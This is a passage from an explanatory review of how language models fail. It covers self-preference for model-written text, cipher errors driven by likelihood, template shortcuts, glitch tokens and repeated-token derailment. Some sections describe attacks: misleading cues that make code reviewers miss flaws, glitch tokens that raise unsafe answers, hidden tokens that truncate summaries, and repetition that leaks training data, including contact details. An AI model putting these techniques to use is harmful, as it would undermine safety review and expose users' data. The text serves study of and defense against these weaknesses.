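where y_ij is the share of choices in which model j picked the text that model i had written. It consists of an overall average μ, the general appeal of writer i's texts (a_i), model j's general liking for model-written text (c_j) and noise (e_ij). The bonus γ applies only when a model judges its own writing. Żatuchin estimated this bonus at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. The analysis could have missed a very small bonus, but would have detected one of five points 97% of the time.

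The bias is easier to exploit because models share it. A seller who has one model rewrite an advert does not need to know which model the customer uses. Many sellers may gain this advantage without intending to manipulate anything, just by using a chatbot to write. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the price people would have to pay for access to a good model to avoid being at a disadvantage.

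The cause remains unclear. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Model-written text may be easy for many models to predict, which would explain their shared preference. People also tend to like what is familiar, so human and model preferences might have broadly similar causes, even though different texts are familiar to each. Laurito and colleagues raise the possibility that models penalise signs of the author's race, class or gender, which human texts sometimes contain. Part of the effect would then be a human social prejudice.

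Attackers can exploit biases that models share with people. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to look for security flaws in computer code and changed only the accompanying information, such as the author's reputation or the verdict of an earlier check. Psychologists have long known that such cues influence people, and most of the models shifted in the expected direction. In a simulated review system, false information of this kind made the models miss up to 97% of the flaws they had previously detected. However, the author's reputation or the earlier verdict shifted some models in the opposite direction, which a simple copy of the human bias would not explain.

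### Reward models and single words

Post-training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers by how much it predicts people would approve of them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) examined ten publicly available reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method ranks every possible single-token answer, including those that nobody would have thought to test. They compared the rankings with human judgements.

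The rankings differed starkly between reward models, even those from the same company. At most one of several conflicting rankings can match any single human ranking, but that alone does not show that the mismatches are specific to machines. People also disagree about the greatest thing ever, and different raters may have influenced different reward models. The developers also built their reward models on different language models, which may have contributed their own preferences.

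Some reward models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and both can appear in the ranking. People would treat these as the same answer, so any difference between their scores has no obvious human counterpart.

An attacker could exploit an overrated word if a system used the reward model to choose between answers. Exploitation can also happen without an attacker. Post-training optimizes for high scores, so it can make the assistant produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, whether or not people would approve. The single-word rankings show where such errors might lie, but most real answers are much longer, and a word's score on its own may be a poor guide to its effect within a paragraph.

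## Mistakes predicted from training on next-token prediction

Tests designed for people mostly find weaknesses that people have. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the task that training prepares a language model for, predicts which mistakes should follow, and then tests for them. It compares these mistakes to back pain, which people get partly because they walk on two legs with a spine that evolved in mammals walking on four.

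A language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next token of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They also expected it to do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. This approach requires no access to the model's weights or activations, unlike methods that start from its internal mechanisms.

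### Why a likely answer can beat the correct one

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People often use the version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. Each coded letter has one correct replacement, so decoding a silly sentence takes the same steps as decoding a sensible one.

Suppose that a model has to choose between two decodings, A and B, of a coded message x. By Bayes' rule,

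P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(x | A) / P(x | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The ratio in the first brackets is the evidence from the coded letters. The ratio in the second is the prior, which measures how much more likely A is than B as a piece of English. A perfect decoder can rule out every wrong answer from the letters, so if A is correct, P(x | B) is zero and the prior makes no difference. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the prior does affect the result.

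In one of the test messages, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13, the coded forms of the two words differ by one letter. As an invented example, if the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 20 to 1 and ordinary English favours "changed" by 100 to 1, the odds for "chanted" are 20 × 1/100 = 1/5, so the wrong word is five times as likely. If the model read the letters more accurately, at 1,000 to 1, the right word would be ten times as likely. The bias towards "changed" would be as strong as before, but it would rarely cause an error.

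Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure models' priors in isolation. They gave models strings of random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. Random letters give no evidence for one shift over another, so any preference must come from the model. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Meta's Llama 3.2, all small models, clearly favoured some shifts, each in its own pattern. The larger Gemma concentrated on a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. The experiment supports the idea that models bring preferences to a task that offers no evidence. However, it tested preferences between shifts, not sentences, and a model might just favour a particular number. Asking for a number from 0 to 25 without mentioning ciphers would test that.

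### The cipher experiments

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of unlikely ones. The likely sentences came from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers replaced some of the words with less likely ones to make a middle group, then shuffled the words of that group to make the unlikely sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each of the three groups had 100 sentences.

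The effect also appeared in tasks other than ciphers. When the task was to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, the corresponding scores were 83% and 2%. GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 showed the same tendency in nearly every case where a model could do the task at all.

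*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the longer preprint, compares how well GPT-4 encodes and decodes rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when it turned coded text into likely English sentences and only 21% when it turned such sentences into code. The difficulty of the cipher itself can't easily explain this gap. The main difference is that the correct answer is ordinary English when decoding and gibberish when encoding.

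The prediction about common tasks was also correct. Rot-13 appears over 100 times as often in internet text as the cipher with a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. At rare shifts, its wrong answers were often famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. The formula predicts such errors because, when a model can barely read the code, its answer depends almost entirely on the prior. Claude 3 could decode messages with some of the rare shifts, although its accuracy also peaked at 13.

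These scores come from prompts that asked only for an answer. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but both effects remained. They argue that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, but don't claim that any are impossible.

### What remains in later models

OpenAI's o1 was an early test of whether training for reasoning would remove the effects. It learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to a preview version of o1 from September 2024. On the cipher, it scored 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap was still 45 percentage points.

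The advantage of common tasks shrank much more. Earlier models were far better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores so close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded likely sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but did worse with 12 when the sentences were less likely.

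o1 also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers in all four tasks where the researchers varied likelihood, and more on second-letter acronyms, even though its accuracy on those was almost perfect. A difficulty that barely affects a model's accuracy can therefore still increase the computation it uses. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likelihood may influence how o1 writes each step, how it chooses between lines of reasoning, or both.

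*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, tested in December 2024. With a shift of 3, the model decoded all the texts made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. Each figure is based on only 25 texts. Nonsense words may also split into more and stranger tokens, which could by itself make them harder to decode. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by building their unlikely sentences from real words.

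Evidence from newer models is less direct. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 had to decode text in which an unknown cipher had replaced each letter with another. The original texts were in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, but GPT-5.1 consistently guessed English. English is presumably the most common language in its training text, so the guess fits the argument, though a human codebreaker who received the request in English might start with the same guess. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in some ciphers. Names are hard to predict from context, so these errors also fit the argument, but counting errors by type does not isolate the effect of likelihood.

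The prior's effect on accuracy should keep shrinking as models read the evidence better. It may disappear when a model can write and run a program to decode the message, since the program applies the same rule to every letter. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better, but did not test this systematically. The prior could still affect accuracy when a model answers quickly, without tools, or from evidence that is hard to read.

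### Answers that follow a sentence's grammar

Training on text can also teach a model which sentence patterns go with which topics. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines whether models use these patterns as a substitute for meaning. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same sequence of parts of speech, which the paper calls a grammatical template, but the second is meaningless. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to both.

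For a controlled test, the researchers further trained three sizes of OLMo-2 Instruct, an open model with public training data. The new training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author. Each kind had its own deliberately vague template. For example, the template linking a place to its country contained the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

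Shaib and colleagues then kept the template but replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms that reversed the meaning, or random words of the right grammatical type. They also paraphrased the sentences, which kept the meaning but changed the grammar, and put each fact into a template that belonged to another kind of fact. In the table, the first number in each pair is the accuracy with the fact's own template (or a paraphrase of it), and the second is the accuracy with a template from another kind of fact.

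| Wording | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

Replacing words with antonyms barely lowered accuracy, but switching to another template roughly halved it. The models evidently relied more on the familiar sentence pattern than on whether the words affirmed or denied a connection. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but their accuracy still dropped when the template changed.

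The results for random words do not support the idea, suggested by the Paris example, that grammar alone can produce the answer. If it could, accuracy with random words should have been higher in a fact's own template than in another fact's. It was no higher, and it was low overall. A model that answers "France" to a meaningless question about Paris may just associate the two names.

The training set also encouraged the shortcut. The wording was so vague that the sentence pattern was almost the only clue to which kind of fact the model should supply, and relying on it was a sensible way to do the task. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to depend on sentence patterns, but not how often they learn to do so in ordinary training.

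Shaib and colleagues looked for the same dependence in models they had not trained further, using instructions from FlanV2, a public collection of training examples. For the task of classifying tweets as positive or negative, they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% with templates they classed as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% in the same comparison. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they cannot confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

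The way they sorted the templates is also a problem. They counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. But a model that fails with the original wording will often fail with synonyms too, whatever caused the first mistake, so some of the gap would appear even in a model that didn't rely on grammar.

### People also read what they expect

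Human readers also rely on expectation. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. This error, which psychologists call the Moses illusion, looks much like OLMo-2's insensitivity to antonyms. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that people process likely sentences more easily and do better at tasks they have practised. They suspect that people depend less on likelihood because they can apply one abstract procedure to any shift and any sentence, but they say a strong claim would require testing people in the same settings.

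In such a test, people would decode the same likely and unlikely sentences with shifts of 12 and 13, using a table of letter replacements. They would need enough time pressure to make about as many mistakes as the model, because with unlimited time they would make too few to show any effect. The researchers would then check which wrong words people wrote. If people also wrote "changed" for "chanted", their errors would match the model's in trigger and direction. Expectation would then be a plausible common cause, and the model's preference for likely answers would have a human analogue.

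The gap between common and rare shifts seems less likely to affect people than the preference for likely sentences does. Someone with a letter table should find a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13. But reasoning reduced this gap the most in o1, while the preference for likely sentences persisted more.

A fair test would teach people invented facts in fixed sentence patterns, as the researchers taught OLMo-2, and then show them the versions with antonyms and random words. Both people and models should be allowed to answer that a sentence makes no sense, because without that option "France" may just be the best available guess.

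### Predicting an error and causing one

Someone who can predict that a model will make an error cannot necessarily control its answer. In the template experiments, an unfamiliar pattern made OLMo-2 less accurate, but the accuracy scores do not show that it pushed the model towards any particular wrong answer.

The cipher errors come closer to an exploit because their direction is predictable. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word of a likely sentence with an unlikely word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the correct answer. Someone who wanted to cause this mistake could choose an improbable message or make the input harder to read, but could only push the model towards text that was already likely. For example, a forger might get a model to misread an unusual clause in a blurred contract as the standard one, but could not use the same weakness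 to cause the opposite error.

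## Glitch tokens that models barely saw in training

A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that rarely or never appeared in its training data and that the model handles erratically. The cipher errors, by contrast, come from text that appeared very often in training.

### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across these tokens while studying how the embeddings of GPT models group by meaning. They sorted the tokens into clusters and looked up the one nearest to each cluster's centre, expecting a typical member, but the same few odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of them didn't belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. Many were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

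Web searches explained little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat them. They worded the request twelve ways and set the model to always pick its most likely next token. It sometimes replied that it could not hear the user. At other times it gave an unrelated word, spelled out a different one or insulted the user. One token produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, although this setting should always produce the same answer. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that the top tokens had such similar probabilities that tiny rounding errors changed which one the model picked.

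They then ran the whole vocabulary through the GPT-3 model and tested the few thousand suspicious tokens on ChatGPT, where 374 caused problems. They called 241 of these "merely confused" and the other 133 or so "truly weird". Many of the "merely confused" tokens were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

### How a token stays almost untrained

Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from a different, smaller body of text than the training data. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is frequent enough in this text gets its own token. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the odd tokens to the internal code of shopping websites,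 and "SolidGoldMagikarp" to a Reddit username. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces several long tokens of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to a single document that repeated dummy text to show how long a variable name can be.

The model then trains on other text, where such a string may hardly occur. Training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears in the input. Otherwise the embedding keeps its random starting value, or drifts towards zero if the developers use a setting that gradually shrinks unused weights, and the later layers never learn how to process it.

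The unembedding changes at every step, because the model scores every token each time it makes a prediction. In the simplest form of training, the vector u_i of token i changes by

Δu_i = −η(p_i − y_i)h.

Here h is the model's final vector, p_i is the probability it gave the token, and η is the step size. The value y_i is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes u_i away from h. The vectors of all unseen tokens receive much the same pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction, which gives those tokens very low scores. The model can therefore fail to repeat a glitch token both because the input carries little information and because the model has learned never to write that token.

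Comparisons between models support this account. GPT-NeoX 20B's developers trained it on the dataset they used to build its vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in it. OLMo v1.7, which has the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 178. The two models differ in other ways, but OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in it. The counts correlated strongly with the signs of poor training in the weights. For GPT-2's vocabulary, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports that the rarest tokens in a public collection of web text overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens.

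### Finding glitch tokens automatically

Land and Bartolo first rank the vocabulary by its weights. In models whose embeddings and unembeddings are separate, the tokens with the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. Other models use one set of vectors for both purposes. For these, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of entries known to be unused, which gives u_ref, and calculate each token's distance from this average as

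C_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, they found 191 such tokens, about nine tenths of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

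| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

In most models, confirmed glitch tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Qwen1.5 had more, probably because its developers started with a large vocabulary from OpenAI and added to it.

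This method depends on the weights showing a particular pattern. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, instead search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction,

H(t) = −Σ_v P(v | t) log P(v | t),

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Starting from one token, the search looks at its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space, estimates which of them have the highest entropy, tests eight and continues from the most uncertain one.

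Among the first 2,000 tokens checked, this search found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method. It found 532 on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 186 for their method, but slightly fewer than their method on Qwen2.5 7B. The counts depend heavily on how a glitch token is defined. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 in the version of Llama 2 7B they tested, while Wu and colleagues count a token whenever the model's top prediction is wrong on three different prompts, even if the right token still had a fair chance.

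### Tokens seen too rarely or too often

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examines the unembedding without running the model at all. The method breaks the unembedding down into directions and measures how strongly each one can affect the scores. Each token then gets the total

w_i = Σ_k S_k |U_ik|,

where S_k is the strength of direction k and U_ik measures how much token i takes part in it. Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average are candidates. They made up 4.9% of the vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B. In the OpenAI model, they included empty reserved entries and Chinese lottery spam. Miyashita did not compare the candidates with lists of known glitch tokens, so some may be harmless rare words.

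Miyashita thinks the strongest directions reflect text that the model saw too often. Some in Qwen2.5-1.5B contained vocabulary that Miyashita judged unfit to print, and they were present both before and after post-training. In principle, these words are the opposite of glitch tokens, because the model has learned them well and can produce them easily.

The weights don't always show which of the two problems a token has. In Gemma-2-2B, the tightest cluster consisted of English words spelled with "ſ", the long s of early printed books, and Miyashita concludes that Gemma trained on many historical documents. But Land and Bartolo found tokens with the same letter among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models. They also expect the vectors of unseen tokens to point in a common direction, which would produce a tight cluster too. The cluster might mean that Gemma saw very few such documents.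 Counting the tokens in the training data would settle this, as it did for OLMo.

### Current open models and a repair

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including several from 2026, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Results for five of the models are below.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one task |
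|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.5% |

These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, but they don't show that glitch tokens have become more common. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model's reply does not match it exactly, and they include tokens that Land and Bartolo excluded, such as incomplete characters. Some of their glitch tokens, such as "rastructure", are word fragments that resemble the "merely confused" group from 2023. A model can also know what a token means without having learned its letters, so a wrong character count is weak evidence of a glitch.

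The failures can still affect ordinary use. When a user asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, the model described a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, the same letters became two normal tokens, and the model correctly described a library of icons.

This suggests a repair, which is to give the model the same text as a series of normal tokens. Deleting the merge that creates the glitch token does this, but on Qwen3.8-27B it increased the total number of failures, because it fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure". Without the merge that creates "rastructure", it split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, which the model failed to handle.

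GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens in the input without changing the model's vocabulary. Before deployment, it tests up to eight alternative splits for each glitch token and stores the best one. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and, by design, left normal tokens unchanged. The rate was still 82% when only repeating the token counted, so the repair does more than make spelling easier. Always splitting the token into single characters did much worse. On questions, copying tasks and code that contained glitch tokens, the repair raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%. Developers have to rebuild the list of splits for every new version of a model, which took up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

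The repair leaves the text unchanged and alters only how it is divided into tokens, yet many of the failures disappear. Those failures must therefore depend on the tokens rather than the text's content. Glitch tokens also fit the engineering explanation better than KataGo's weakness to rings does, because developers can avoid most of them by building the vocabulary from the text they will train the model on.

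### Unusual splits of familiar text

Models perform surprisingly well on text that is split into tokens in ways they had not seen in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* by splitting ordinary text either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance three models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
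|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some unusual ways of splitting text into tokens even helped. Llama normally receives 1000000 as "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The tolerance comes mostly from post-training. Models trained only to predict text answered in garbled words when their input was split into single characters, though their answers sometimes showed they had understood the question. Zheng and colleagues found that models treat oddly split text as if it contained spelling mistakes. A model trained only to continue documents reproduces those mistakes, but post-training teaches an assistant to reply in its own style.

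A random split uses familiar tokens in a new order, whereas a glitch token is itself unfamiliar. The models can evidently combine familiar tokens in new ways, which is also why GlitchPatch works, so their weakness is much narrower than a general inability to handle unfamiliar input.

### The comparison with an unfamiliar word

People often meet words they don't know, and may also mistake a fragment for a familiar word. A hurried proofreader might see "ignty" and think of "sovereignty". The "merely confused" tokens therefore have a plausible human analogue, although none of these studies tested people.

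The comparison fails for the "truly weird" tokens. Someone who has never seen "SolidGoldMagikarp" can still copy it, because its letters are familiar and visible. The model receives only an entry number, so it can't use the letters unless it has learned them. A closer equivalent would be asking someone to read out the first word on a missing dictionary page, given only the page number. They couldn't do so either, but they would presumably notice that the page was missing. The GPT-3 model's claim that it couldn't hear resembles what people say when they miss a word, and it may have learned such replies from human text. But the cause, an almost untrained embedding, has no obvious counterpart in a human reader.

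### Disruption or a chosen output

Glitch tokens reliably disrupt a model, but they give an attacker little control over what it does next. Wu and colleagues found that models were, on average, much more uncertain after glitch tokens than after normal ones, so no particular answer stands out. Individual tokens can have stable effects, as when ChatGPT regularly repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" in early 2023. But Rumbelow and Watkins discovered this response rather than chose it, and another token's response changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks. An attacker could collect such effects and use a convenient one, but would need more than a single token to get a specific sentence. Algorithms that search for whole prompts sometimes include rare tokens in them.

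An attacker may not need to control a model's exact answer, because disrupting the model can be enough. Land and Bartolo found a token that appeared to make GPT-4o end its text, which someone might hide in a document to cut a summary short. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, but to only 6.1% after the repair. Since the wording of the requests did not change, the glitch tokens probably caused the difference.

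Whether a glitch token in one model also affects another depends largely on their vocabularies. Llama 3 and Qwen extended an older OpenAI vocabulary and share many of its glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo also found strings that caused problems in Claude 2.1 but had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different vocabulary. A new vocabulary may split the same string into several well-trained tokens.

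## Why repeating one word can derail a model

Repeating a familiar word enough times can also derail a model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to keep repeating one word. The model repeated it several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text. Much of it was nonsense, but a small part matched the training data word for word, including passages from novels, computer code and people's contact details.

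Nasr and colleagues identified memorised text by searching nine terabytes of public data for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the model's output. They recovered over 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of queries. Post-training had taught the model to reply as an assistant, but after the drift it wrote like a model that only continues internet documents. The repeated word somewhat influenced the topic, since words about literature tended to lead to novels and poems, but an attacker could not choose the passage. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw before publishing it. They reported that the attack did not work on the other commercial models they tested.

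The model drifted only if the word was a single token. With multi-token words, it either kept repeating them correctly or declined to continue. Even among single-token words, the most effective ones made the model output training data over 100 times as often as the least effective. The number of tokens in a word should make no difference to a person repeating it, so the cause probably lies in how the model processes tokens. Outsiders could not examine GPT-3.5's weights, but Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a likely explanation in open models.

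### Why the first token receives so much attention

Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate their own shares of attention and draw on different information. A head's shares must add up to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful. Most models learn to put it on the first token, which becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token in a 4,096-token text. The share was often more than half in all but the two lowest layers. Removing the first few tokens badly damages such a model's performance.

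The first token suits this role because a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore draw on the first, which can draw only on itself. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token also contributes unusually small vectors when other tokens draw on it, so a head that puts most of its attention there adds little to the processing of the text.

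In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that it can be useful for a head to do nothing, because if every head in every layer kept mixing information between tokens, the tokens' vectors would become too similar. They propose that the sink lets a model limit this mixing.

### How a model recognises the first token

Yona and colleagues worked out the details mainly in Llama 2, which receives no direct signal that a token is the first one. The model encodes position by rotating the vectors that determine the attention shares, and these rotations mostly convey how far apart two tokens are.

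In Llama 2's first attention layer, the heads attend more to tokens that differ from the one they are processing. Most tokens have a different token somewhere before them, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its output contains no information from any other token, which marks it as the first. Yona and colleagues found a single neuron (one unit in the step that updates each token's vector separately) that perfectly distinguished first tokens from later ones.

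Shortly afterwards, one or two other units, called sink neurons in the paper, react to the mark and add very large values to the token's vector. Later layers then give this token a large share of their attention. The first layer has therefore learned to find a token that has attended only to itself, rather than the token in position one, though these are usually the same token.

### Why many identical tokens look like one

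A run of identical tokens breaks this rule. Suppose that a text consists of one word three times and that each copy contributes the vector v = (4, −2) to the attention layer. If the third copy gives the three tokens shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its output is

0.2v + 0.3v + 0.5v = (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)v = v = (4, −2).

The first copy gives itself a share of 1, so its output is also (4, −2). Any other shares would produce the same output, because shares always add up to 1 and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The output of attention alone is therefore the same for three copies as for three thousand. Position affects only the shares, so it doesn't change the output either. The copies leave the first layer with identical vectors, and the same thing happens in the next layer.

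A real prompt has other tokens before the run, such as an instruction. Suppose that there is one of them, that it contributes a vector u, and that all tokens receive equal shares. After n copies, the output is

(u + nv) / (n + 1),

and its distance from v is ‖u − v‖ / (n + 1). With 3 copies, a quarter of the original difference remains, and with 99 copies, only a hundredth. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version. For a fixed number of earlier tokens, the difference between the last copy in a long run and the same token on its own shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n in a single layer, and it also vanishes in a model with many layers. When they repeated words such as "cat" 500 times in Llama 2, the outputs of the first attention layer clearly approached those for the single word.

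The model then treats the later copies like a first token. The same sink neurons amplify them, and they attract far more attention than ordinary words, which disrupts the rest of the processing. These false sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

The calculation could also explain why longer words didn't derail GPT-3.5. If a word consists of two tokens with different vectors, repeating it produces a mixture of the two, which may not resemble either token on its own.

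### Interventions and new triggers

Yona and colleagues tested whether the sink neurons produce the large values by setting the neurons' output to zero. In all four models, the vectors of the first token and of the repeated tokens became much smaller, so the same few neurons cause the large values in both.

The repair is more selective. It leaves the first token alone and, at every later position, sets the sink neuron to the value it had at the second token, where a sink does not normally form. The model therefore keeps its useful sink but can't create false ones. Yona and colleagues show two examples in which the repair reduced the drift in Llama 1, but they do not measure how often it works.

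Yona and colleagues measured the repair's side effects on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 2's scores changed by −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. Llama 1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness but otherwise barely changed. Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five tests, so the repair may make that model slightly worse, although the researchers call all the changes negligible.

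The mechanism also made it possible to predict triggers that nobody had found by trial and error. In Llama 2, different heads of the first layer handle different groups of tokens, and often one head is enough to mark a token as first or not first. A head that attends to tokens outside its own group should have none to attend to if all the tokens come from that group, even if they are different words. Yona and colleagues tested short sequences of this kind, and the tokens' vectors became almost as large as those of a first token. A filter that blocks repeated words would miss such inputs. The researchers did not measure how often these sequences make a model drift.

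The explanation has other gaps. Some words did not create false sinks in Llama 2 however often the researchers repeated them. Since the proof covers every token, these words may need more repetitions, or other factors may protect the model. The exact behaviour of the first layer was also specific to Llama 2. The mechanism explains why repetition derails a model, but not why the model then outputs training data. As an example of such leakage, Yona and colleagues report that Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, produced a description of 3D printing after 50 repetitions of a common word. The description only paraphrases a page in the training data, so the model might have written it from general knowledge.

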